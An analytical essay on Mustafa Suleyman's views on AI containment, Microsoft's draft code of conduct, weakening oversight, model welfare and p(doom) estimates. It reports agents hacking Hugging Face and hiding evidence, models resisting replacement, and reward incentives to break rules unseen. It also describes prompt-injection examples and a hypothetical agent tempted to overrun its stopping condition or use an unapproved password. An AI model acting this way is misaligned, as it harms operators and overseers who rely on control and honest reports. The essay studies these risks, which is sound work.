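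General ability may also return because the work requires it. Suleyman expects medical superintelligence to include "highly capable planning and prediction in operational clinical settings". To plan a hospital's work, a system has to predict what nurses, suppliers and insurers will do, and how managers will react if they dislike the plan, which could include turning the system off. A system that can plan around a shortage of beds has much of the skill it would need to plan around its own shutdown, whether or not it ever has a reason to. In his clean-energy example, AI creates and manages the workflows for designing and deploying scientific breakthroughs, which is also a broad job.

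Programming is even harder to confine, because a system that can write software can build tools for tasks that its makers never gave it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposed hiding all program code from a limited AI so that it could never improve itself. Another replied that this might be impossible, since understanding structure is probably integral to general intelligence. Even if hiding the code worked, few companies would want to sell an AI that can't program.

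Restricting autonomy is therefore more likely to work than restricting the domain, especially when the restriction, unlike MAI-DxO's medical instructions, is enforced outside the model. A spending limit that a bank enforces stays just as effective as the model becomes more capable, unless the model finds a way around the bank's controls.

### Oversight is getting harder

Such restrictions still need somebody to notice when a system tries to get around them. In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that such attempts are becoming harder to notice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used pre-release tests to track the properties of frontier models that let people catch undesirable behaviour. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

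AISI had anticipated the problem. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a May 2026 report, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, about how oversight could degrade. The institute defines oversight to include auditing a model before release and investigating incidents afterwards, as well as watching a system at work. Bostrom's tripwires would also depend on oversight. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

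AISI reasons much as Suleyman does. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "alignment is not solved" and concludes that this makes oversight more important. But it also reports that developers typically use one frontier AI to monitor another. This makes it hard to put containment strictly before alignment, because the developer has to trust the monitor to do its job. A weaker, better understood model would be easier to trust as a monitor, but it might also miss more.

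Containment can still work when oversight weakens. A computer with no network connection stays disconnected whether or not anyone understands the model running on it. But developers decide how much freedom to give a model partly by watching how it behaves. If they can see less, they should give it less freedom, even though their customers will mostly be asking for more.

Alignment is no more certain to work than containment. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, expects that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In a June 2026 interview summarized by Reed (2026), he said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working once systems become superhuman. This makes Suleyman's advice to have containment ready first sensible, but also more demanding than it sounds, because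 a laboratory that follows it would have to hold back more capable models whenever its ability to oversee them falls behind.

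## What would Microsoft's draft code of conduct require of its models?

Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on September 14, 2026. The code describes how Microsoft's AI systems should behave, whereas Suleyman's pledge of December 2025 concerned what the company would do if a system might escape its control. Microsoft worked on the code for five or six months, consulted experts and then gave the public six weeks to comment. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for Microsoft's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

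Microsoft opens the draft with its ten-year forecast for superintelligent systems and describes containing, controlling and aligning them as "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", MediaPost reported. Microsoft rejects a race to an all-purpose superintelligence and says it is willing to give up some generality, autonomy or capability. Suleyman's 2025 essay had already proposed limits on generality and autonomy, but capability is a bigger sacrifice because customers choose models largely by what they can do. Without a rule for when to make these sacrifices, a company could stay willing for years and never make one.

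### The order of authority

Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes a chain of command that puts the code first, the policies of "operators" second and the preferences of users third. Operators are the people and organizations that build products on Microsoft's models, and Microsoft makes them responsible for using the models appropriately.

An airline that builds a booking assistant can tell the model to discuss only travel. But if the airline tells the model to lie to passengers about their right to a refund, the model should refuse, because the code forbids deceiving people and takes precedence over the airline's instructions.

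Nothing else that a model reads has authority by default, whether web pages, files, tool outputs or messages from other AI systems. This rule is a response to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions where a model will read them. For example, an email might contain "forward this inbox to the address below", and a vulnerable assistant might do it. Hennis is pleased to find the rule in a code of conduct, since companies usually leave the subject to their security papers. The rule won't stop these attacks by itself, because a model receives instructions and other content as one stream of text and can confuse the two.

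Neither operators nor users can lift the code's "absolute constraints". Сизов lists cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes among the things they prohibit. The ban on cyberattacks is hard to apply because Microsoft also wants its models to help defenders. The code distinguishes defensive research from the capability to carry out an attack, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command*.

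A bank's security team might ask a model to prove that a flaw in the bank's own server is real. The most convincing proof is a program that breaks in, but the same program would also break into any other bank that uses the same kind of server. The model could describe the flaw and withhold the program, but the bank might then put off an urgent repair. So even with an absolute ban, the model has to judge which requests the ban covers.

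### Correction, shutdown and hidden reasoning

The draft code would forbid Microsoft's models from ever resisting interruption, override, correction or shutdown. According to Сизов, a broader clause would forbid them from escaping human control through deception, collusion, self-reinforcement or any other mechanism that would leave authorized people or systems unable to reliably direct them, change them or turn them off.

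The clause refers to *authorized* people because, if a model shut down whenever anyone told it to, a competitor could sabotage it by putting "stop work now" on a web page. A web page has no authority, so a model that ignores the message is not resisting shutdown.

Accounts of the transparency rules differ. Reuters reports that models must communicate in ways that people can understand. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, describes a ban on models hiding their reasoning. Hennis says models must not obscure the records of their actions or hide information from human auditors. A model could meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, an agent might write clear messages and keep an accurate log of every action without showing why it acted. A model that reaches an answer without writing out its reasoning has not hidden anything,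 but an auditor still has no reasoning to check. It would help if Microsoft stated whether models must show their reasoning or only avoid disguising it.

Most of these clauses describe what a model should choose to do, so they are alignment, not containment. The rule "Never resist shutdown" is an example of what Suleyman calls "asking nicely". Stating it does not solve the problem of getting a system to follow it, which corrigibility researchers study.

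Under the draft code, models should also work with minimum privilege, meaning no more access to a computer system than the job requires. This is closer to containment, because an operator can enforce it from outside by withholding passwords.

### An agent reaches its stopping condition

An agent that works on its own must have an agreed stopping condition. Once it meets that condition, it may not continue or restart until someone renews its authorization.

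Suppose a furniture retailer uses an agent to merge duplicate records in its customer database. The manager and the agent agree that the agent will stop at 6 p.m. or after 10,000 records, whichever comes first. At 6 p.m. it has merged 9,400, and reaching 10,000 would take about twenty more minutes.

The agent should stop, report what it has done and ask whether to go on. It must not finish the job just because the manager would obviously want it finished. It also must not secretly schedule a program beforehand to merge the rest at midnight, since the code requires models to disclose "durable operations" before they run. If the agent finds a note in the database saying "run extended to midnight", it should ignore the note, because file contents have no authority. If the manager extends the deadline to 8 p.m., the agent can carry on.

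Suppose 50 of the remaining records are locked, and the agent has found an administrator's password that would open them. The manager approved the merge but not the use of that password. The agent should leave the 50 records alone and report that it could not complete the task.

A stopping condition is much more practical than the Copilot feature that asks permission before each action, because the agent interrupts its user only once, but the work may go unchecked until then. If the agent has misunderstood what counts as a duplicate, the manager discovers this after 9,400 records instead of after the first. The agent should have to stop sooner when the work is riskier.

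The stopping point also has to be safe. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system might do more harm by stopping than by finishing, so a rule that it must stop anyway depends on the judgment of whoever chose the stopping point.

An operator who doesn't trust the agent to stop can set the database to cut off its access at 6 p.m., which enforces the rule even if the agent would otherwise continue. Microsoft could do a lot for containment by building such cutoffs into its products instead of relying on models to comply.

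### Failing on purpose

According to Hennis, Microsoft also wants its models to fail at a task if success would "meaningfully violate" the code, out of concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to get a job done. Reuters describes a stricter rule, under which models must consider *any* violation a failure. The word "meaningfully" would let a model finish a useful job despite a trivial breach, but the model would have to decide what is trivial.

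Counting a violation as a failure may be too lenient once Microsoft starts training models on the code. Suppose a model earns 1 point for completing a task and 0 for honestly failing, and it can complete a particular task only by breaking the code. Let *q* be the chance that the graders notice and *v* the penalty if they do. Breaking the code then earns an average of (1 − *q*) − *qv* points, which is more than honest failure earns whenever *q* is less than 1/(1 + *v*).

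If the graders score a violation the same as any other failure, *v* is zero, and breaking the code raises the model's average score unless they catch every case. With a penalty of 9 points, breaking the code no longer raises the average once they catch one case in ten. These numbers are invented, and training doesn't always produce the highest-scoring behavior, but it does make that behavior more likely. So Microsoft should score a violation much lower than a failure.

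Heavy penalties might also lead a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, or to conceal its violations better. Better concealment would lower *q* and make violations advantageous again, so graders would have to get better at detecting violations as well as penalize them.

Customers may not like the results. Hennis warns that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as Microsoft intended, and advises companies to tell their service desks this before users complain. A rival's model that finishes more jobs, partly by cutting corners, could seem better until something goes wrong.

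### Which models, and when?

The code applies only to MAI models, which Microsoft AI develops itself. Microsoft states in the glossary that the code does not extend to other models simply because the company uses or hosts them. Hennis gives the example of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Microsoft has built its MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model into Copilot, and the code covers the model but not the product around it. A programmer who switches to another company's model within Copilot may therefore not notice that the code no longer applies.

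The gap includes MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system that is Suleyman's favorite example of humanist superintelligence. It performed best with OpenAI's models, which the code doesn't cover.

Microsoft says in the preface to the draft code that its approach is still under development and that it is not using the document to train models. It planned to publish a revised version in late 2026 and use it for models developed in 2027 and beyond. Suleyman told Reuters that the open questions for the consultation included whether AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state. These questions are worth asking but have little to do with keeping control of a superintelligence.

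In the conclusion, Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and not a guarantee of how its models behave today. The code does not replace safety, legal or governance processes, and its chain of command does not change anyone's legal or contractual obligations. So if an MAI model had refused to shut down in October 2026, the failure would have embarrassed Microsoft but would not have broken any promise in the code.

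Hennis advises companies to treat the code as evidence, not as a control. This seems right, and the evidence is useful because several clauses are specific enough to test. For example, a customer could run an agent past its stopping condition 1,000 times and count how often it kept working. But the code does not make Suleyman's pledge to halt dangerous projects any easier to check, because a rule that a model must accept shutdown does not specify when Microsoft should shut a project down.

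The draft's timing drew attention to the limits of one company's rules. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had sometimes tried to hide the evidence. Suleyman told Reuters that this was "a warning shot". Agents that followed his code would not have done either, but the code would not have covered OpenAI's agents, even if Microsoft had been hosting them.

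Two days before the code appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing AI development. It included giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to the company. Сизов describes Microsoft's document as more down-to-earth than Amodei's, since it deals with the values and red lines for training particular models. He also reports that Microsoft supports placing evaluators inside laboratories. According to Bishop, Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing".

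Suleyman asked for something more modest when he told Herrera that coordination "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Third parties with that information can warn people about a model, though they may have no power to stop it. He added that laboratories had suggested embedded evaluators for years but had not decided who would be neutral enough, what the work would involve, when it would start or what role regulators would have. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact.

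### Does concern for a model's welfare make it harder to control?

Microsoft says in the draft that its AI is "not conscious", and rejects legal personhood, rights and "the idea that models might deserve welfare". Anthropic, by contrast, says in its constitution that it is "deeply uncertain" whether its Claude models could develop sentience or moral status. Reuters presents this as a difference between the two companies' documents, and Suleyman thinks it also affects whether people can keep control of AI at all.

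He first made the argument in an August 2025 essay about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning a system that shows the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. He saw no evidence that existing models were conscious, but he feared that many people would come to believe they were and would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He advised building AI for people rather than building it to be a person.

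This would threaten control even if the machines were perfectly obedient. If a company wanted to retire a faulty companion used by 10 million people, and only 1% of them believed it was a person, 100,000 people would think the company was about to kill somebody. The company could still switch the companion off, but it might be afraid to.

Suleyman's own plan to give everyone an AI companion makes this more likely. People won't stop feeling attached to a companion just because a 37-page document describes it as not conscious.

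In September 2026, Suleyman wrote an essay criticizing Anthropic's treatment of model welfare. He argued that a model taught to consider its own interests is harder to control. This is plausible, because such a model may conclude that shutdown or retraining would damage those interests, which gives it a reason to resist. A company that wants an obedient model would be foolish to add that reason for no benefit.

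However, developers would still need to find a way to control models that have no interests of their own, since almost any goal can give a system a reason to keep running. Suleyman shows that self-concern could make control harder, but not how much harder.

Developers can also consider a model's welfare without giving it a veto, just as a vet can care about a dog's suffering and still insist on the leash. Anthropic tries to separate the two in its constitution by asking Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Suleyman could answer that the language about welfare and the instruction about oversight will conflict in training, and that nobody knows which will have more influence on a much more capable model. This is his strongest argument, and researchers could test it by training otherwise identical models with and without the language about welfare and comparing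 how often they resist correction.

Anthropic's main reason for studying welfare is moral uncertainty. If there is a real chance that a model can suffer, easy precautions seem worthwhile, such as letting it end a persistently abusive conversation. But Anthropic has also given a reason based on control. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its released models after retiring them, because in tests some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A model that expects its weights to be kept has less to lose from being turned off.

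Both companies think a model might resist being replaced, but they disagree about the remedy. Anthropic's approach looks sensible for models that already behave as though they want to survive, whatever the cause, and Suleyman's for deciding what to teach the next model. With either approach, people still need to be able to turn a model off even if it resists.

If Microsoft trains its models to deny having any interests, a model that has learned to avoid shutdown may also learn not to mention that tendency. Auditors would lose a warning sign, and the training would undermine the code's ban on hiding information from them. Microsoft could also reduce this risk by penalizing resistance to shutdown while leaving models free to report whatever inclinations they have.

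The flat statement that MAI models are "not conscious" is also stronger than Microsoft needs. The code will guide models that nobody has built yet, and scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Suleyman may well be right about these models, but a rule that a model must accept correction whether or not it is conscious would give people the same control.

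## What has Suleyman said about doom and alarmism?

Since 2023 Suleyman has both warned of an AI catastrophe and complained about other people's warnings, sometimes in the same month. His statements are easier to compare in date order, along with what prompted them.

### 2023: a signature and a "bonkers distraction"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Suleyman signed it as head of Inflection AI. Other signatories include his DeepMind co-founders, Hassabis and Legg, and two senior Microsoft executives who were not yet his colleagues. The statement gives no probability of extinction and doesn't specify how AI might cause it, so people could sign it whether they mainly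 feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus or that AI would turn on people.

That September, Suleyman told *MIT Technology Review* that "the existential-risk stuff" had been "a completely bonkers distraction". Confino reported that he wanted people to discuss more practical issues, such as privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that extinction deserves the same priority as nuclear war. He may have meant that the talk was a distraction although the risk was real, since "stuff" could refer to either. In the same interview, he suggested that developers might need a license to let an AI update its own code, "just like for handling anthrax or nuclear materials", which implies that he thought the danger was real.

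He also called it "nonsense" to panic about whether governments could regulate AI. "We're totally going to be able to regulate it," he said, using methods that had already worked for things like aviation. Yet he was promoting a book whose first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and in which he treats this same appeal to past regulation as pessimism aversion. He could fairly reply that regulation is only one part of containment, but someone who read only the interview would not know that he thought the problem was hard.

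He sounded quite different the same month on the 80,000 Hours podcast, whose regular listeners were used to hearing about AI disasters. He said that the risks of the next ten and twenty years "couldn't be more important", and explained his dislike of doom talk as tactical. Officials who had barely heard of AGI had heard of "the paperclip thing", a thought experiment in which an AI destroys humanity to make more paperclips. Suleyman thought this was a terrible introduction to the subject. Even in 2020, he said, such talk "isolated people that we wanted to get on our side". National security officials listened more readily when he talked about people misusing AI.

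This explanation is believable, and it removes much of the contradiction. But it also makes his beliefs harder to work out, because if he plays down the risk of extinction to win over officials, he might equally play it up for an audience that already worries about it.

Some of his disagreement with the doomsayers was substantive, though. He did not think that training a larger model could by itself produce one that escapes, deceives people and acquires resources, an idea he called anthropomorphism. He also believed that models were becoming easier to align as they grew, saying "the larger they get, the better job we can do at aligning them". He was talking about chatbots that no longer produced racist or toxic text, which is far less than keeping control of a superintelligence. Still, it gave him a reason to be more hopeful than people who expected larger models to be harder to control.

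### 2024 and 2025: a new species and a healthy fear

In April 2024, a month after Microsoft hired him, Suleyman gave a TED talk in which he recommended thinking of AI systems as "a new kind of digital species". According to Quartz, he said the usual word, "tools", did not capture what they could do. He offered the comparison as a way to contain the technology and keep people at the center of it. Microsoft AI's page about the talk, *What is AI anyway?*, calls the comparison "an unignorable metaphor". Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?* shows him using it again that October on stage with Reid Hoffman.

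Seven months before the TED talk, he had complained about anthropomorphism. Calling AI a species doesn't strictly contradict that, since a species doesn't have to resemble humans. But species compete for resources and fight to survive, and he had told 80,000 Hours that imagining AI grabbing resources and breaking out of its box was a distraction.

In August 2025 Suleyman described AI that seems conscious as "inevitable and unwelcome". Fortune (2025) reported that the neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that it was unwelcome but called it "a design choice" by technology companies rather than inevitable. If Seth is right, companies can avoid the problem instead of only preparing for it. Suleyman now criticizes Anthropic for choosing badly, which brings him closer to Seth's position.

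In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman rejects "binaries of boom and doom" and, within a few paragraphs, admits that nobody he has met knows how to guarantee control of AI. He also lists pessimism, along with orthodoxy and "totalitarian tendencies", among the things humanism has fought off. In the interview where he warned of a "suicide mission", he called himself an accelerationist who wants to go as fast as possible, according to Albergotti. The two remarks are compatible if he means as fast as people can while keeping control, but most self-described accelerationists would not accept that condition.

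Later that year he called it "crazy" to declare that superintelligence will replace our species, according to a Windows Central headline. He may have meant that it won't happen, or he may have been complaining about technologists who would welcome it. The second reading fits better with what he said on December 29 as guest editor of the BBC radio program *Today*.

On the program, he said that anyone who was not "a little bit afraid at this moment" was not paying attention. The National (2025) reported that he called fear "healthy and necessary" and urged people to demand an ethical approach to AI. The Independent's *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman warns against 'uncontrollable' AI* adds that he thought AI could become uncontrollable within a few years without proper regulation. In 2023 he had told people not to panic about regulation. The two positions are consistent, since a little fear is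 milder than panic, but by the end of 2025 his emphasis had shifted from reassurance to warning.

### One week in September 2026

Hubinger published his estimate in early September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Many people took his post as a communications blunder, or as fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

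Axios points out that other prominent people had given similar figures for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. But Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton's estimate covers three decades. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would come to about 27% over three, so Hubinger's figure is more alarming than Hinton's, even though both start at 10%.

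Suleyman responded to the estimate in his interview with *Fortune* on September 14. Herrera does not print the question, so Suleyman may have been asked whether he agreed, what his own figure was, or something vaguer. He called the estimate "not really a helpful frame" and explained it as a sign that people were worried about how fast AI was advancing. Hubinger was worried, but he had also estimated the chance of extinction, and Suleyman didn't say whether he thought that estimate was wrong.

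He also did not comment on the other half of Hubinger's statement, the lack of a plan for control. He could hardly have objected to it, since he had written in 2025 that nobody had a reassuring answer. So he had already accepted the main reason for Hubinger's worry, but he rejected expressing that worry as a percentage.

The same week, Suleyman published his essay against Anthropic's work on model welfare. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes him in its headline as calling for an "urgent public debate" and warning of a "catastrophic threat to human civilization". *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he then told the BBC that AI could become a "silicon species" competing with humans. He had just dismissed a 10% chance of extinction as an unhelpful frame, so it is easy to see why people find him inconsistent.

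Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) reports that Suleyman thinks AI could become a new species if people give it its own objectives and resources. The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026) describes a system that sets its own goals, earns its own money and owns its own assets. Suleyman says today's AI has no consciousness, emotions or inner motivations and only performs the tasks people give it. To keep it that way, he wants companies to be more open about how they train and evaluate models, along with independent scrutiny and better monitoring.

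A conditional warning can sound terrifying and still imply a small overall risk. For example, someone who thinks a silicon species would have a 50% chance of destroying civilization, but that there is only a 2% chance of anyone creating one, would put the risk from this source at 1%. Hubinger's estimate had no such condition, so he and Suleyman were answering different questions. But Suleyman can't think the creation of such a species is very unlikely, because he accuses one of the world's leading AI companies of already heading in that direction.

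His conditions also leave out some of the danger. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did not need legal rights or property, and a more capable system might not need them to escape control. Refusing to let AI own anything is still a sensible precaution, because a system with assets could pay for its own computers and would be harder to stop, but it would not prevent every kind of takeover.

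The computer scientist Wendy Hall welcomed the substance of the debate but objected to alarmist framing from parts of the AI industry, which she thought risked scaring the public instead of informing it. The News International does not report whom she meant. Her criticism seems to apply to Suleyman at least as much as to Hubinger, because the idea of a rival species is more frightening than a percentage and less informative about how likely the danger is. In 2023, Suleyman made much the same complaint about paperclips.

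### Has he ever given a figure?

Suleyman does not appear to have published his own p(doom) or given one in an interview. In September 2026 he rejected the framing of somebody else's estimate, which is weaker than declining to give his own when asked.

Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who also signed the 2023 statement, did decline to give a number. When *Fortune* asked her in August 2026 for the odds of extinction, she answered "It's not zero" and said that anything beyond that would be a guess. Her answer makes clear that she accepts the risk is real and doesn't claim to know its size. Suleyman's remark about frames makes neither point clear, so people have had to infer his view from his other statements.

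Suleyman came closest to naming a figure in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he mentioned giving "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade". That could mean 2% or 30%, since both are nontrivial when everyone's lives are at stake. "Some kind of existential threat" is also vague. He had been discussing AI that improves itself out of control, but he didn't say whether he meant that humanity would die out, lose control permanently or only face a serious danger of either. It is therefore unclear whether the risk he had in mind in 2023 was higher or lower than Hubinger's claim of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

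In that interview, he also hinted at why he dislikes such estimates. He recalled a 2011 AI safety conference in Oxford where people passed around a sheet of paper and wrote down when they expected AGI. The answers varied enormously, and he concluded that "we're actually really bad at making these estimates". He was talking about dates, but someone who distrusts experts' guesses about when AGI will arrive has at least as much reason to distrust their guesses about whether it will kill everyone.

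The link to an article by Okemwa on the news site Windows Central could easily mislead people searching for Suleyman's probability of doom. It wrongly attributes to him a warning that the odds of existential doom are "nearly absolute". The article's figure, 99.999999%, comes from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Suleyman has said nothing of the kind, and it would make little sense for somebody who believed it to lead a superintelligence team.

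### What has changed since 2023?

The table sorts his main statements by subject and period.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The main near-term danger; "focus on misuse" | A further problem, after controlling the labs' own systems | Seldom the center of his warnings |
| Loss of control | A serious problem for later; larger models are easier to align | Nobody has "a reassuring answer" | AI with its own goals and resources could become a rival species |
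| Timing | About ten years away | Self-improvement and autonomy begin within five or perhaps ten years | AI outperforms people at many office tasks by 2027 or 2028 |
| Tone | Existential risk is a "bonkers distraction" | No "boom and doom", but fear is "healthy and necessary" | A 10% estimate is not "a helpful frame" |

In 2023 Suleyman advised people to talk about terrorists and other bad actors, but by 2025 he was mostly talking about systems that their own developers might fail to control. His job had also changed, from building a chatbot to leading a superintelligence team, so interviewers now ask him whether he can control what he builds.

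A cynic would add that Suleyman's emphasis has always suited his business. Dismissing existential risk as a distraction helps a company sell a friendly chatbot, and worry about AI that nobody can control helps a company sell controllable AI. This commercial motive is a reason to be careful with his statements, but it doesn't show that he disbelieves them. Albergotti thinks the concern is genuine, because Suleyman was talking about these dangers long before ChatGPT made them a popular subject.

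His forecast of when loss of control might become a danger has changed less than his tone. In 2023 he expected it in roughly ten years, around 2033. In December 2025 he expected self-improvement and autonomy to begin emerging between about 2030 and 2035. Some of his growing alarm could therefore come from having less time left to prepare, rather than from a change of mind. Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, from June 2026, suggests that he now thinks superintelligence is close.

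Suleyman has probably become more worried about whether AI can be controlled. In 2023 he did not think anyone had solved misalignment, but he saw alignment improving as models grew. In his 2025 essay he no longer expressed that hope, and he worried about systems that continue to improve after they surpass people. This suggests that he changed his mind but doesn't prove it, because his hopeful remark was about chatbots and his later worry was about much more powerful systems.

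Suleyman has consistently disliked talk of doom, but his objections have changed. In 2023 he objected to the subject of superintelligence, which he thought put officials off. In 2025 he objected to a debate with only two outcomes, and in 2026 to putting a percentage on the probability of doom. He can hardly make the first objection now that superintelligence is his own subject, but he can still make the other two.

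Some of the apparent inconsistency also comes from who chose the topic. Suleyman has given most of his frightening warnings when he picked the subject, in a book, a TED talk, his essays and the BBC program he guest-edited. His dismissive remarks are mostly about how other people describe the danger. He seems to think the risk is serious and his own way of talking about it is the useful one. An interviewer could test this by asking him for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036 and printing the question with his answer.

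## Are there good reasons to refuse to state a doom probability?

Suleyman called Hubinger's estimate an unhelpful frame and did not explain why. Others who have given detailed reasons for disliking such numbers disagree completely about how large the risk is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the AI safety community is alarmist, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A dislike of p(doom) is therefore very weak evidence of how large somebody thinks the risk is.

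### "Doom" can mean several things

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The choice of definition can more than double a person's estimate. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period. Both numbers appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, and either could be taken as his p(doom).

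People also misreport the deadlines attached to these estimates. Hubinger's estimate was for "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) has the same mistake. If the risk were equal in every year, 10% over the decade would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

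These are good reasons to specify the event and the date, but not to refuse to give a number. The phrase "a serious risk of catastrophe" is just as ambiguous, and readers are less likely to notice that it is.

### There are no past cases to count

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a probability has no authority by itself, and that a government needs to know where it came from before acting on it. They give the example of two people announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years.

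An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to estimate its risk that way. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid ruin the world's harvests, but they can still estimate the risk. They have seen thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones happen, and they can use physics to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to do that much damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or what governments will do about it.

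That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record would be almost useless for deciding whether to trust it here. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never says less than 1% would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet if the events range evenly from impossible to certain, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, on a common scoring rule, that this forecaster was worse than one who always gave the true probability. Few of the forecasts would be about events less likely than 1%, and rounding those up to 1% would barely change the score.

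This is a convincing reason to distrust anybody's exact figure. Hinton, who said "more than 50 percent" in 2024 and more recently 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such estimates are making a wild guess. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worries that the public doesn't hear these figures as guesses. When the head of alignment at an AI company says "10%", most people assume it is an expert's measurement.

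But Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of these estimates in public policy. They believe a state should not restrict people's freedom because of guesses that reasonable people can reject. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which would include a laboratory deciding whether to continue a dangerous project.

Their own conclusion also goes further than their argument supports. They say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. He agreed that policies should be worth having even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be worth having if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that people sometimes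 know whether a measure will raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but supporters of restrictions can make the same argument.

### The chance depends on what people do

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls it "defeatist" to give a single probability instead of one for each way society might respond. A person may have a high p(doom) because they think people can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think people can but won't. If most experts mean that people won't, but everybody hears that they can't, the experts' numbers could discourage efforts that would have worked.

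For example, suppose Anna and Ben both put p(doom) at 40%. Anna thinks it is 40% whatever governments do. Ben thinks it is 75% without a treaty and 5% with one, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will sign. Ben has an excellent reason to campaign for the treaty and Anna has none, but nobody could tell this from their shared figure.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a similar point about asteroids. If astronomers found one heading for Earth and everybody was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection mission for that reason would be a terrible mistake.

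Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. This is a useful question, since it makes them explain how they think the disaster would happen. But most policies lower a risk without eliminating it, and anyone choosing between two of them will want to know how much each lowers it, which requires estimating the probability of extinction under each policy.

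Forecasters can give conditional probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For 2030, the median estimate was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. A single figure would have combined these with a guess about the speed of progress, and readers could not have separated them. So this objection to p(doom) supports stating more probabilities.

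### The 2022 tournament

The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind. The 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. There were prizes for good explanations, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute.

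The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, and if humanity went extinct, no forecasters would be left to reward. For questions beyond 2030, they therefore rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. They hoped the easiest way to do this would be to think hard about the question itself.

A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for AI.

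| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

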